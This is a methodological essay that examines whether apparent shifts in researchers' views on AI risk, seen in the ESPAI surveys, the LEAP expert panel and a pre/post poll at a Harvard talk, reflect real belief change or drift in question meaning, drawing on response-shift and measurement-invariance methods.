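### Did different people answer?

If the 2023 sample simply contained fewer worried researchers, the extinction means should have fallen along with the "extremely bad" mean, since the same people answered those questions. The interval for the extinction questions includes falls of up to three points, so a change in the sample may explain some of the five-point fall in the "extremely bad" mean, but probably not all of it.

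In 2022, 738 people answered at least one question, but only 559 (76%) answered the one about HLMI's impact. In 2023 the figure was 97%, and respondents could not skip the question. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that drop-out can't have biased the results, but its figures are for 2023, so they support the level of worry measured that year but do little to support the comparison with 2022.

The 179 people missing from the 2022 figure could have been less worried than those who stayed, perhaps because speculative questions put them off. If only 24% of them would have given at least 10%, the share for all 738 would have been 42% instead of 48%, and the fall would shrink from ten points to about four. The fall would disappear only if no more than about 7% of them would have given at least 10%. That is hard to believe, particularly as most of them probably left before they saw the question. At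 least a hundred of them had already given usable forecasts for HLMI or full automation, so an analyst could check whether their forecasts differed from those of people who stayed.

**Venues.** The organisers contacted a random half of the authors at two conferences in 2022, and all the authors they could reach at six venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues say that authors from the original and added venues held similar opinions, but their published comparison covers only forecasts of dates, not the "extremely bad" question. For 35 of 38 milestones, the two groups' dates differ by less than a year.

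If the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML were as worried as the 2022 sample, 48% of them would have given at least 10%. For the overall figure to be 38%, only about 24% of the other participants could have done so. It seems unlikely that two groups that agree so closely on dates would differ this much on danger. AI Impacts has already linked respondents to their venues, so it could settle this quickly.

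The response rate hardly changed between the waves, but the mix of respondents could still have changed. In 2023 the organisers looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee.

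These gaps would distort a trend only if they differed in 2022, and the organisers report no such check for that year. Still, most of these characteristics have little to do with worry. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median of 5%. Among all 2023 respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 59% among those with 1,000 citations and 48% among those with 20 years in their field.

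AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median extinction risk as the whole sample, which is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. But the median stayed the same between the waves while the high answers changed, and a small group of committed respondents can affect the high answers much more than the median.

### Direct standardisation

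Analysts can adjust for a change in the mix of respondents if they know which group each person belongs to. In direct standardisation, the analyst takes each group's answers from the new wave but gives the groups the weights they had in the old one:

standardised share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Gp_G

Here w is a group's share of the first wave, p is the proportion of that group who give at least 10% in the second wave, and G is the number of groups. The difference between the standardised share and the share who gave at least 10% in the first wave is the change within groups. The rest of the reported change is a composition effect.

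Region of education is a natural example because it is one of the few characteristics linked to answers about extinction in ESPAI. In 2023 the median across the extinction questions was 10% for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. Group medians can't be averaged to get the overall median, so this invented example uses shares of respondents instead.

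| First degree | Share of wave 1 | Gave 10% or more, wave 1 | Share of wave 2 | Gave 10% or more, wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 50% | 56% | 30% | 54% |
| Elsewhere | 50% | 44% | 70% | 42% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 100% | 45.6% |

The reported share falls by 4.4 points. If the groups are weighted as in the first wave, the second wave's share is 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 42% = 48%, two points below the first wave's 50%. Those two points are the fall in worry within the groups, and the other 2.4 come from the smaller proportion of respondents educated in Asia.

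Changes in where respondents were educated can't explain much of the real fall. Even with a 12-point gap between the groups, as in the example, the share educated in Asia would have to drop by 83 percentage points to lower the overall figure by ten points. The groups differ even less on the "extremely bad" question, where the median was 5% in every region.

Standardising ESPAI's waves properly would be harder than this. Respondents state their region and workplace on the last page, so neither is recorded for those who dropped out in 2022. An analyst who standardised on region would leave out the people whose absence might have biased the figure. Standardisation also corrects only for characteristics the organisers record. For example, after the first 2012 presidential debate, demographic weighting did not remove the apparent swing to Romney.

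The most promising characteristic is how much thought a respondent has given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which the organisers recorded in both waves. But the published breakdown for 2023 needs checking against the raw data first. In that breakdown, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, as did 34% of the 621 who had thought little. Those two groups would account for nearly all of the 38% of respondents overall who did so, leaving almost nobody among the roughly 970 others. The same paper gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%.

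### The forecasts of dates are a stronger case

The expected date of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the same two waves, and this change holds up against most of the objections above. The organisers kept the question's wording constant. In 2022 they asked it in the first part of the survey, before most dropouts had left, and about 90% of respondents gave a usable forecast for either HLMI or full automation. The two groups of authors in the venue comparison answered this same question, and their forecasts differed by only three months.

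Other forecasts moved in the same direction. The forecast date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, and so did the dates for 21 of the 32 tasks in both waves, by varying amounts. Grace and colleagues tested each task separately among respondents who received fixed probabilities. The expected wait changed by a statistically significant amount for seven tasks, and all seven waits became shorter, by between 1.9 and 6.1 years. Only one or two of 32 tests should be significant by chance, and those could go in either direction. The fourteen months between the waves would by themselves shorten the wait by a little over a year, which is less than any of these seven changes.

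Forecasts for 11 tasks moved later. The average task moved only one year earlier, so most of the change was in expectations about the more distant future. A year of excited news coverage could have made short timescales sound normal and shortened many answers at once. Comparing the questions with one another would not reveal a shared cause like this. But researchers had also seen ChatGPT and its successors, which gave them good reason to revise their forecasts.

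Differences in data processing could also have created a false shift, but the organisers recalculated the 2022 forecast with their newer code before comparing the waves, which moved it from 2059 to 2060. They also treated answers of "never" differently in the two waves. In 2022 they replaced them with the latest date that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. Grace and colleagues found that the choice of upper limit made no difference to the 2023 results.

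### The longer comparison with 2016

The 2022 wave looks unusual next to those of 2016 and 2023. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, so comparing only 2016 with 2023 would suggest that worry hadn't changed.

Other answers did not return to their 2016 levels. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023. The share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The rise between 2016 and 2022 is about four standard errors, even though only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022. Most of that rise was in the share who wanted "much more" priority, which grew from 14% to 33%.

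That growth in the share of respondents who wanted more safety research is the best evidence in ESPAI of a lasting change in attitudes to AI risk. The organisers used the same question and the same four examples of safety research in both waves, and invited authors from the same two conferences. Safety research probably received more attention in 2022 than in 2016, which should have made respondents less likely to ask for more.

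It's less clear that individual researchers changed their minds. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so many respondents had not yet entered their area in 2016. The field may have changed partly because newcomers held different views. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey, to compare the same people's answers over time, but it doesn't appear to have published the results.

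Adding the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues to the series could be misleading. Its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, so the medians would run 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%. But Zhang's team had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns that much of the data is not directly comparable with its own.

### Which invariance tests are possible?

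Nobody appears to have published an invariance test of ESPAI. A full test is difficult because each respondent saw only some of the questions. Each respondent answered at most one extinction question and saw either the three questions about Russell's problem or the one about priority for safety research.

A factor model can handle such gaps if the groups share some questions. In ESPAI, the only question about danger that everyone was meant to answer concerns HLMI's long-run impact. The analyst would therefore have to link the groups through that question, which is the one she suspects has drifted.

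The largest useful set of questions for one person is that question, one extinction question and the three about Russell's problem. In 2022 perhaps 150 people answered all five, split between the two extinction wordings. That is enough to detect only a large drift, and the item asking how hard Russell's problem is may not measure worry at all. The eleven harms from 2023 would make a much better scale, with 1,345 respondents and four answer options per item, but the organisers did not ask about them in 2022. If they kept the list in 2024, an analyst could compare 2023 and 2024 properly.

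A simpler test needs only the published averages for two questions. If the "extremely bad" question and the extinction questions measure the same worry equally strongly, their means should change by the same amount. The "extremely bad" mean fell by five points and the extinction means by 0.2. If answers to all the questions vary to a similar degree, that difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so at least one of the questions probably drifted or measures something the others don't.

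The averages can't identify which question is the anchor. The extinction questions are better candidates, since they describe the outcome more fully and come at the same late stage of both surveys. If they are the anchor, researchers' worry about catastrophe stayed about the same, and the 2023 questionnaire lowered answers to the "extremely bad" question. If the "extremely bad" question is the anchor instead, worry fell, and something must have raised the extinction answers by almost exactly enough to hide the drop.

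## Can a question change its meaning for the same experts?

A panel removes most composition effects, but its members may still read a question differently the second time. Researchers can now study this with LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, whose members have answered one question twice, about nine months apart.

### LEAP's first repeated question

In summer 2025 the institute asked how large AI's net impact on human society would be by the end of 2040. Panellists spread 100% across six levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies roughly as seismologists rank earthquakes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the levels and the examples panellists saw.

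| Level | Label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

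A panellist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability the panellist gives each one. Someone who puts 30% on Level 7, 50% on Level 8 and 20% on Level 9 has an expected level of 7.9.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. The institute reports these averages, with the public's for comparison.

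| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. If those percentages are of the 264 people, about 40 made a large move up and 29 a large move down, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

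The rise in the averages is harder to explain by chance. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, the shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. The average change of 264 people would then have a standard error of about 0.05, and the averages of both expert groups rose by at least four times that.

The institute also reported which level each person considered most likely. Among matched experts, the share whose top choice was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. A top choice can flip when someone moves two percentage points, so this rise can look like a bigger change than 0.20 levels. A panellist who goes from 36% on Level 7 and 34% on Level 8 to the reverse has a new top choice, but their expected level rises by only 0.02.

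None of these figures measures worry. Level 10 would fit either human extinction or a golden age. In the same 2026 wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that LEAP's ninth wave included a question about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute can measure a change in that belief only once it repeats the question.

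### Did panellists expect more, or read the scale differently?

A real change in belief is the most natural explanation for the rise. AI systems were improving quickly. On METR's benchmark, the longest software tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time went from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while it was still open. Panellists who had seen nine months of such results had good reason to expect more from AI by 2040.

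The experts may also have changed how they read the labels. The examples leave a wide gap between social media (Level 7) and electricity (Level 8), and panellists must decide where the internet or the smartphone would go. Suppose a panellist in 2025 reserved "technology of the century" for something that rebuilds every industry, as electricity did. By 2026 she has heard many speakers compare AI with electricity, and she uses the label for anything that changes most people's jobs. If she moves 20 percentage points of probability from Level 7 to Level 8, her expected level rises by 0.20, which equals the experts' average rise, even though she expects the same future as before.

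The institute's averages for all experts in each wave could reflect either a change in beliefs or a looser reading of the label. The probability of Level 8 or higher rose from 63% to 70%, while that of Level 9 or higher rose only from 32% to 35%. The larger rise was at the boundary between "decade" and "century", where a looser reading would also raise the probability.

Panellists could also interpret "net impact" differently. One might subtract AI's harms from its benefits, while another counts both as impact. If they both expect enormous good and enormous damage, the first will choose a low level and the second a high one, and either could switch interpretations between waves. LEAP panellists have misread more precise questions than this. Besides the dispute over the scenario question, the institute dropped a question about AI in school lessons from its analysis because forecasters had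 interpreted it in opposite ways.

Events will not settle which reading was right either. In 2025 the institute told panellists that it would never resolve the question because the question was "inherently subjective", and it offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead of accuracy.

The surrounding questions changed as well. Murphy and colleagues list the 2025 questionnaire, in which the impact question came after questions on a mathematics benchmark, driverless taxis, employment and the three progress scenarios. In 2026 panellists also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive and what might enable or block it. The institute's summary does not give the order of the 2026 questions, but if these came before the impact question, panellists had just imagined a machine outperforming nearly all professionals and would probably have found Level 9 easier to picture.

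### What the public group can show

Members of the public took part in the same two waves, and their average rose by only 0.07. If the new surroundings raised everyone's answers equally, and the public's beliefs did not fall, the effect was at most 0.07. Subtracting 0.07 would leave a rise of 0.13 for experts and 0.32 for superforecasters.

However, the assumption that earlier questions affect every group equally is shaky. In the first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. People who think longer about one question may be more influenced by it when they answer the next. The public also lived through the same nine months of AI news, so its beliefs probably didn't stay fixed while the experts' changed.

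The comparison with the public is weakest for detecting changes in meaning. If arguments among experts led them to use "technology of the century" more loosely, most of the public would have missed those arguments, so the small rise among the public would not show whether the experts' reading had changed.

### Response shift in health research

Most of what researchers know about such changes in meaning comes from medicine, where patients rate their own quality of life before and after treatment. Someone who has had severe fatigue for months may describe a moderately tiring day as a good one. In 1999 Carolyn Schwartz and Mirjam Sprangers gave the working definition of response shift that the field still uses. It distinguishes recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation. Recalibration is the same as beta change, and the other two together make up gamma change.

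A LEAP panellist recalibrates if she starts to apply the label "technology of the century" to smaller changes. She reprioritises if she starts to give scientific discoveries more weight than jobs when she judges AI's impact. She reconceptualises if she used to count only economic effects as impact and now also counts catastrophes.

Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies that looked for response shift. 130 studies found at least one such effect, but most tested for many, and only 16% of the 4,868 tests detected one. The median size of recalibration was mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and the medians for the other two types, reprioritization and reconceptualization, were rarely above 0.15.

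Measured against a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels for individual changes, LEAP's experts rose by roughly 0.23 standard deviations and its superforecasters by 0.44. Recalibration of the size common in patients could explain all of the experts' rise, but probably not all of the superforecasters'. Experts may well recalibrate less than patients do, because illness changes both a patient's life and the private standard she judges it by, whereas a panellist judges the outside world on a scale with named examples.

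### Oort's procedure

Frans Oort's *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (2005) showed how to use the factor model to separate response shift from true change when the same people answer several items twice. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) explains the method in four steps.

1. The analyst fits the same factor model to both occasions, with all loadings and intercepts free to differ.
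2. She makes all the loadings and intercepts equal at once. If the fit hardly worsens, she has no evidence of response shift and goes straight to the last step. Testing everything together protects her from the false alarms that many separate tests would produce.
3. If the fit does worsen, she looks for the parameters responsible, freeing them one at a time. She reads a changed intercept as recalibration and a changed loading as reprioritisation. If an item starts or stops reflecting the latent variable altogether, she reads that as reconceptualisation.
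4. She leaves those parameters free and compares the average of the latent variable on the two occasions. The difference is her estimate of true change.

She can then split the change in any one item. In an invented example, concern about AI rises by 0.25, an item's loading goes from 0.8 to 1.0, and its intercept falls by 0.10. With average concern set to zero in the first wave, the change in the average answer is:

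−0.10 (recalibration) + 0.2 × 0.25 (reprioritisation) + 0.8 × 0.25 (true change) = 0.15

The organisers would see a rise of 0.15, when concern alone would have produced 0.20.

*Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change in discrete variables* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2015) applies the method to 485 cancer patients who filled in a general health questionnaire before and after starting drug treatment. The largest recalibration was in bathing and dressing. After treatment began, patients reported fewer limitations in these activities than their answers about other physical activities would predict, by 0.51 standard deviations. They also reported less nervousness (0.30) and more pain (0.23) than their answers to related items would predict.

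Calling such a change "recalibration" goes beyond what the model can establish. Treatment may have interfered less with bathing than with more strenuous activities, and the patients may have reported this accurately on an unchanged scale. The model detects only that answers to one item changed differently from answers to neighbouring items. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about all 11 methods it compares. A gap between the change in answers and the change in the thing measured is necessary for response shift but does not prove it.

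Oort's procedure requires at least three items, so it can't be used on LEAP's repeated question. The six probabilities on the Richter scale don't count as six items because they are parts of one forecast and must add up to 100%. The institute had not repeated any other question by spring 2026.

### Asking people to look back

The then-test needs only one item. At the end of the study, respondents rate their present state and then rate their earlier state again, looking back. Researchers assume that people use the same standards for both ratings because they make them minutes apart. Researchers then treat the present rating minus the retrospective one as the true change, and the gap between the original and retrospective ratings as recalibration.

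For example, a panellist might give an expected level of 7.5 in 2025 and 8.0 in 2026. If she then re-rates her 2025 belief as 7.8, then under the then-test, 0.2 of the 0.5 increase is a change in belief and 0.3 is recalibration.

A then-test asks an expert to answer again as of the earlier survey, which works only if she remembers what she believed. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, checked this kind of recall by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions before radiotherapy, after it, and in a then-test. The two rounds of interviews were typically 46 days apart. Of 162 retrospective answers, only 60 referred to the same period as the original answer and described it in a similar way. One man who was supposed to be recalling the week before radiotherapy was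 thinking of the time before his cancer diagnosis.

The assumption about shared standards also failed. The researchers coded respondents' mental steps and found that standards of comparison differed 83 times between the final rating and the then-test, but only 70 times between the original rating and the final one. One woman with breast cancer explained "tired" as a loss of energy when she described her present state, but in the then-test immediately afterward she explained it as being out of balance because she felt tense.

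People can also misremember in a consistent direction. For instance, patients who expect treatment to have helped may recall being worse off beforehand than they were. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, concludes that researchers should account for recall bias in then-tests. The effect isn't always large. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, medical students rated their earlier ability lower in hindsight than they had at the time, but by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

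Forecasters are likely to find it harder than students or patients do to recall their earlier views. A panellist asked in 2026 what she expected in 2025 knows what has happened since, and may believe that she saw it coming. LEAP panellists explain their forecasts in writing, which provides a better record than memory. In the first three waves, experts' explanations averaged 92 words. A researcher could compare what the same person wrote in two waves, noting which past technologies she compared AI with and whether she counted harms as impact. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

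### Anchoring vignettes

Gary King, Christopher Murray, Joshua Salomon and Ajay Tandon introduced another approach in 2004, in which respondents rate themselves and then rate a few fictional people on the same scale. In their best-known example, people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the fictional people.

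An organiser could do the same for worry about AI, on a scale from 1 ("not worried") to 5 ("extremely worried"). Researcher A expects AI to cause more fraud and some fatal accidents, but expects governments to bring these under control. Researcher B thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill most people this century. Each panellist rates how worried A and B are, then rates their own worry. The organiser records only where each panellist's own rating falls relative to the ratings they gave A and B, using 1 for below A, 2 for level with A, 3 for between them, 4 for level with B and 5 for above B.

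| Panellist | Wave | Own worry | Rating of A | Rating of B | Recoded worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Economist | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Engineer | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Engineer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The economist's answer fell by a point, but so did her ratings of both characters, so her recoded answer doesn't change. She has started to use lower numbers for the same worry. The engineer's answer stayed the same while his ratings of the characters fell, so his worry has risen. If a panellist gives characters A and B the same rating, or ranks them in the wrong order, the organiser may only be able to place her within a range.

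The method rests on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for the characters as for themselves. It fails if the economist rates the characters frankly but understates her own worry to appear level-headed. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each description as the same amount of worry. In a panel, each person's understanding must also stay the same across waves. Suppose the engineer once assumed that anyone with B's forecast must be terrified, but has since met colleagues who hold it calmly. He would then rate B as less worried, and the recoding would wrongly show him becoming more worried even if his own worry had not changed.

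In health research, Sawatzky and colleagues classify a change in patients' ratings of a fixed description as reprioritisation, meaning a change in how patients value the state described. King's method instead treats it as a change in how they use the scale. We can't tell from the ratings alone which interpretation is correct.

LEAP's scale already names past technologies, but panellists don't rate them. If they also rated the internet and the smartphone in each wave, and those ratings rose by 0.2 levels, that would suggest that the whole rise in their AI ratings was recalibration. This evidence would not be conclusive, because people can also change their minds about how much the internet mattered.

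### Practice and drop-out

Repeated questioning can change people's answers, even about plain facts. This effect is called panel conditioning. The US government's monthly employment survey interviews each household eight times over sixteen months. In the first half of 2014, the unemployment rate was about 7.5% among people in their first month and about 6.1% among those in their last, although both groups answered the same questions in the same months. Some of the gap may come from households that stopped replying.

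By April 2026 a LEAP panellist could have taken seven earlier surveys, each with background information on AI. She could also have looked up how other panellists had answered, because the institute published the first results in November 2025. Superforecasters started 0.36 levels below the experts and ended 0.17 below. Some may have raised their forecasts after seeing the experts' answers, which would be a real change of belief but not prompted by new facts about AI.

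The public group is of little help in measuring the effects of practice, because the institute recruited it mainly from highly engaged participants in its earlier studies, who were already used to long questionnaires when LEAP began. A better test would compare long-standing panellists with recent recruits answering the same question at the same time.

Drop-out, or attrition, also limits panels, but a long panel can lose many members and still be useful. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968, had lost about half of its original members by 1989, yet economists who checked it found little distortion in most of its results. In LEAP, the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third.

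At most 399 experts and superforecasters completed the first wave, so the 264 matched panellists are at least 66% of them. If experts left at the same rate as the whole group, and those who left had kept the same forecast, the experts' rise would shrink from 0.20 to 0.13. The rise would disappear only if those who left had lowered their expected level by an average of 0.39 while those who stayed raised theirs. Attrition may therefore exaggerate the rise but is unlikely to have created it.

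### One evening at Harvard

Many things can influence answers over nine months. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a much shorter interval, but its results are still hard to interpret. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after with identical questions, including one about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

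Among the 89 people who could be matched, the mean probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 chose a higher range of probabilities, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. Neither a new wording nor a different set of people can explain the rise, and very little news can have broken in between.

The audience may have found the arguments convincing. They may also have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll, after hearing a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Or the talk may have changed what the question meant to them. Someone who arrived with a vague idea of "severe disempowerment" and left with a vivid one was no longer estimating the probability of the same outcome.

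Drop-out adds to the uncertainty, because 40 of the 129 people who answered beforehand gave no matching answer afterwards. If those 40 started with the same average as the other 89 and did not change their minds, the average rise for all 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Kestin and Soares point out that the largest changes came from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. Confidence also rose, and it rose more among people whose estimates went up, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that beliefs really changed. Both patterns fit a real change in belief, since newcomers have the most to learn. They also fit a change in the question's meaning, because newcomers have the least settled idea of what the question refers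 to and would feel surer of their answers once the speaker had explained it.

A comparison group that heard a talk on another subject would have shown how much people's answers rise just from being asked twice. It would not have separated persuasion from social pressure or from a new understanding of the question, because all three come from hearing this talk. Asking the audience again a month later would have helped identify the effect of social pressure, which should fade once people are back among their own colleagues.

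## How much non-invariance does it take to undo a claimed shift?

Full invariance is rare in survey data. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports that psychologists seldom test for it and that violations are frequent. A survey with several waves therefore probably has at least one item that has drifted. Methodologists disagree about whether analysts may still compare the averages.

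### The dispute over strictness

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, take the strict position that averages can be compared with confidence only under scalar invariance, for at least two items if not for all. Without it, even an unchanged average may be an artefact, for example if concern about AI rises while a new lead-in lowers everyone's answers enough to cancel the rise.

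Talik, Talik and Grassini ran into this problem in 2025 with a four-item scale of attitudes to AI, which they tested on 511 people in Poland, 230 in Britain and 300 in the United States. The items cover whether AI will improve the respondent's life and work, whether the respondent will use it, and whether it is good for humanity. They had to let the last item's loading differ between countries. Requiring equal intercepts then lowered the comparative fit index by 0.025, more than twice the usual limit of 0.01. Under the strict rule, researchers cannot use these data to compare how much Poles and Americans like AI.

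Christian Welzel, Lennart Brunkert, Stefan Kruse and Ronald Inglehart rejected the rule in 2021, in an article that called non-invariance "an overstated problem". One of their arguments is that the best test of an index is what it predicts. Welzel had already complained, in a reply published by Rudnev (2016) as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, that scholars dismiss indices with "meaningful, important and powerful" links to other variables because the items do not cohere. His main example is his own index of emancipative values, which combines World Values Survey questions on matters such as gender equality and personal choice. He would say that if the index tracks how democratic countries are, it measures something real even if some items work differently in different places.

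Bias can also produce the expected correlations. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) argue this in general in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, and *The mismeasure of comparability* tests it in a simulation. Threshold shifts usually weakened the correlation between a country's score and outside measures, but inflated it when the bias ran in the same direction as the real differences.

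Checking whether answers predict behavior helps even less when comparing two waves of one survey. Suppose a new lead-in lowers everyone's answer by five points in the second wave. The researchers who give high answers are still the ones who sign open letters and work on safety, so every correlation within the wave is unchanged.

Welzel's group also argued that most measurement error is random and cancels out when analysts average over a whole country. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, found some support for this in European data on social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries between 2002 and 2024. Simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from scores that allowed for drifting items, although averages can make the results look more certain than they are. Bart Meuleman, who helped test the American trust-in-government questions for invariance,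 and several colleagues rejected such averages in a reply to Welzel, citing evidence of bias in individuals' scores. Bratt points out that they did not address the claim that the bias disappears for whole countries.

Averaging does remove random error, but not an error that everyone in a wave shares, such as the effect of a new wording.

In their most technical argument, in *Against the Mainstream*, their 2023 response to their critics, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert offer a mathematical proof that non-invariance on scales with a top and a bottom is an arithmetic artefact of differences in the group averages. The invented yes/no item about extreme concern shows how this can happen. Agreement is 18% among researchers with average concern and 50% among those one standard deviation above average. It rises with concern at a rate of 22 percentage points per standard deviation around the average, and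 37 around the higher level. If the whole field became one standard deviation more concerned, a factor model for continuous answers would estimate a larger loading, even though the item worked exactly as before.

This is a good reason to run the test with a suitable model rather than skip it. Item response models include the curve that causes the artefact, so they would not show drift here.

In 2023, Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke argued that valid comparisons don't require invariance at all. They reason that four items can change by different amounts and still have an average change, just as a drug can help some patients more than others and still have an average effect. Removing the item that changed most may remove part of what the survey was meant to measure.

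But the average then includes the effect of any rewording. Robitzsch and Lüdtke accept that an analyst may drop an item, but they want a substantive reason, not only a statistical one. A record that the organisers rewrote the question is such a reason, so both sides could agree to set a reworded item aside. They would still disagree about an item that moved for no known reason.

### What each compromise assumes

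Several methods let an analyst compare averages without full invariance. Partial invariance requires her to identify at least two items that have not drifted at all.

Bayesian approximate invariance assumes instead that every item may have drifted a little. Before seeing the data, the analyst specifies how large the drifts are likely to be. A common choice is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01, which puts 95% of drifts between −0.2 and +0.2. Leitgöb and colleagues report that simulations have not settled which variance to use, and they suggest trying several. They also note that the method suits small drifts that cancel out. If one item has moved a long way, the model underestimates its drift and makes stable items appear to have moved.

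Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced the alignment method in 2014. It assumes that most items have not drifted and a few may have drifted a lot. The analyst first fits a model in which every loading and intercept differs between waves. She can then put any change in average concern into this model without affecting its fit, as long as she adjusts the intercepts to match. If the variance of concern is the same in both waves, the adjustment for each item is:

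new intercept = old intercept − change in concern × loading

Alignment estimates the change in concern as the value that makes the intercepts and loadings as similar as possible across waves. The penalty for each difference is roughly its square root, so one large difference adds less to the total penalty than several medium ones. In the example with one reworded question, the four items, each with a loading of 0.8, rise by 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.80. A change in concern of 0.25 leaves one difference of 0.60, for a penalty of 0.77. A change of 0.44 leaves three differences of 0.15 and one of 0.45, for a total penalty of 1.83. The alignment estimate is therefore 0.25.

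The table shows what the methods would estimate, without sampling error, when concern has truly risen by 0.25.

| Drift in the four items | Equal intercepts | Bayesian approximate invariance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, +0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| −0.10, −0.08, +0.04, +0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Alignment gives the right estimate when one item has drifted, and the Bayesian method does when all four have drifted slightly in ways that cancel out. Each is wrong in the other case. The Bayesian estimate here is the same as that of a model that ignores drift, but the Bayesian method reports more uncertainty and shows which items moved. If all four items had drifted, the analyst would see rises of 0.10, 0.12, 0.24 and 0.34, and she could not tell from those numbers which method to trust. Robitzsch and Lüdtke make this objection to all such methods, because each assumes a pattern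 of drift that a short questionnaire cannot test.

Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, applied alignment to a test of civic knowledge that 14 countries gave to 14-year-olds in 1999 and 2009. The two surveys shared 17 questions. Statistical tests decisively rejected equal loadings and equal thresholds, partly because more than 40,000 pupils took part. Alignment found that 33% of the thresholds and 11% of the loadings differed. The average, 22%, is below the paper's suggested rough limit of 25%. Estimated knowledge fell in most of the countries between the two surveys.

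They still recommended checking whether changes in question order, missing answers or pupils' motivation had contributed to the fall. Less motivated pupils would do worse on all 17 questions, and most of that drop would appear as lower knowledge after alignment. The method also fails when most items drift by the same amount, because it then flags the sound items as faulty.

### How large would the drift have to be?

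Fit indices show that a model fits worse, not how much the drift changes the result. Christopher Nye and Fritz Drasgow proposed an effect-size measure in 2011 that is closer to what readers need. For each item, it compares the expected answers in the two waves among people with the same belief:

d = √(average of [(ν₂ − ν₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)η]²) / SD

Here ν and λ are the item's intercept and loading in each wave, η is a respondent's concern, and SD is the standard deviation of the answers. The average is over the respondents in one wave. If the loading has not changed, d is the size of the intercept shift in standard deviations.

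Because of the square, d is never negative, so it does not show when items drift in opposite directions. If one item drifts by +0.30 and another by −0.30, each has a d of 0.30, but the average of all the items does not change. Analysts should therefore also report the signed effect on the whole scale.

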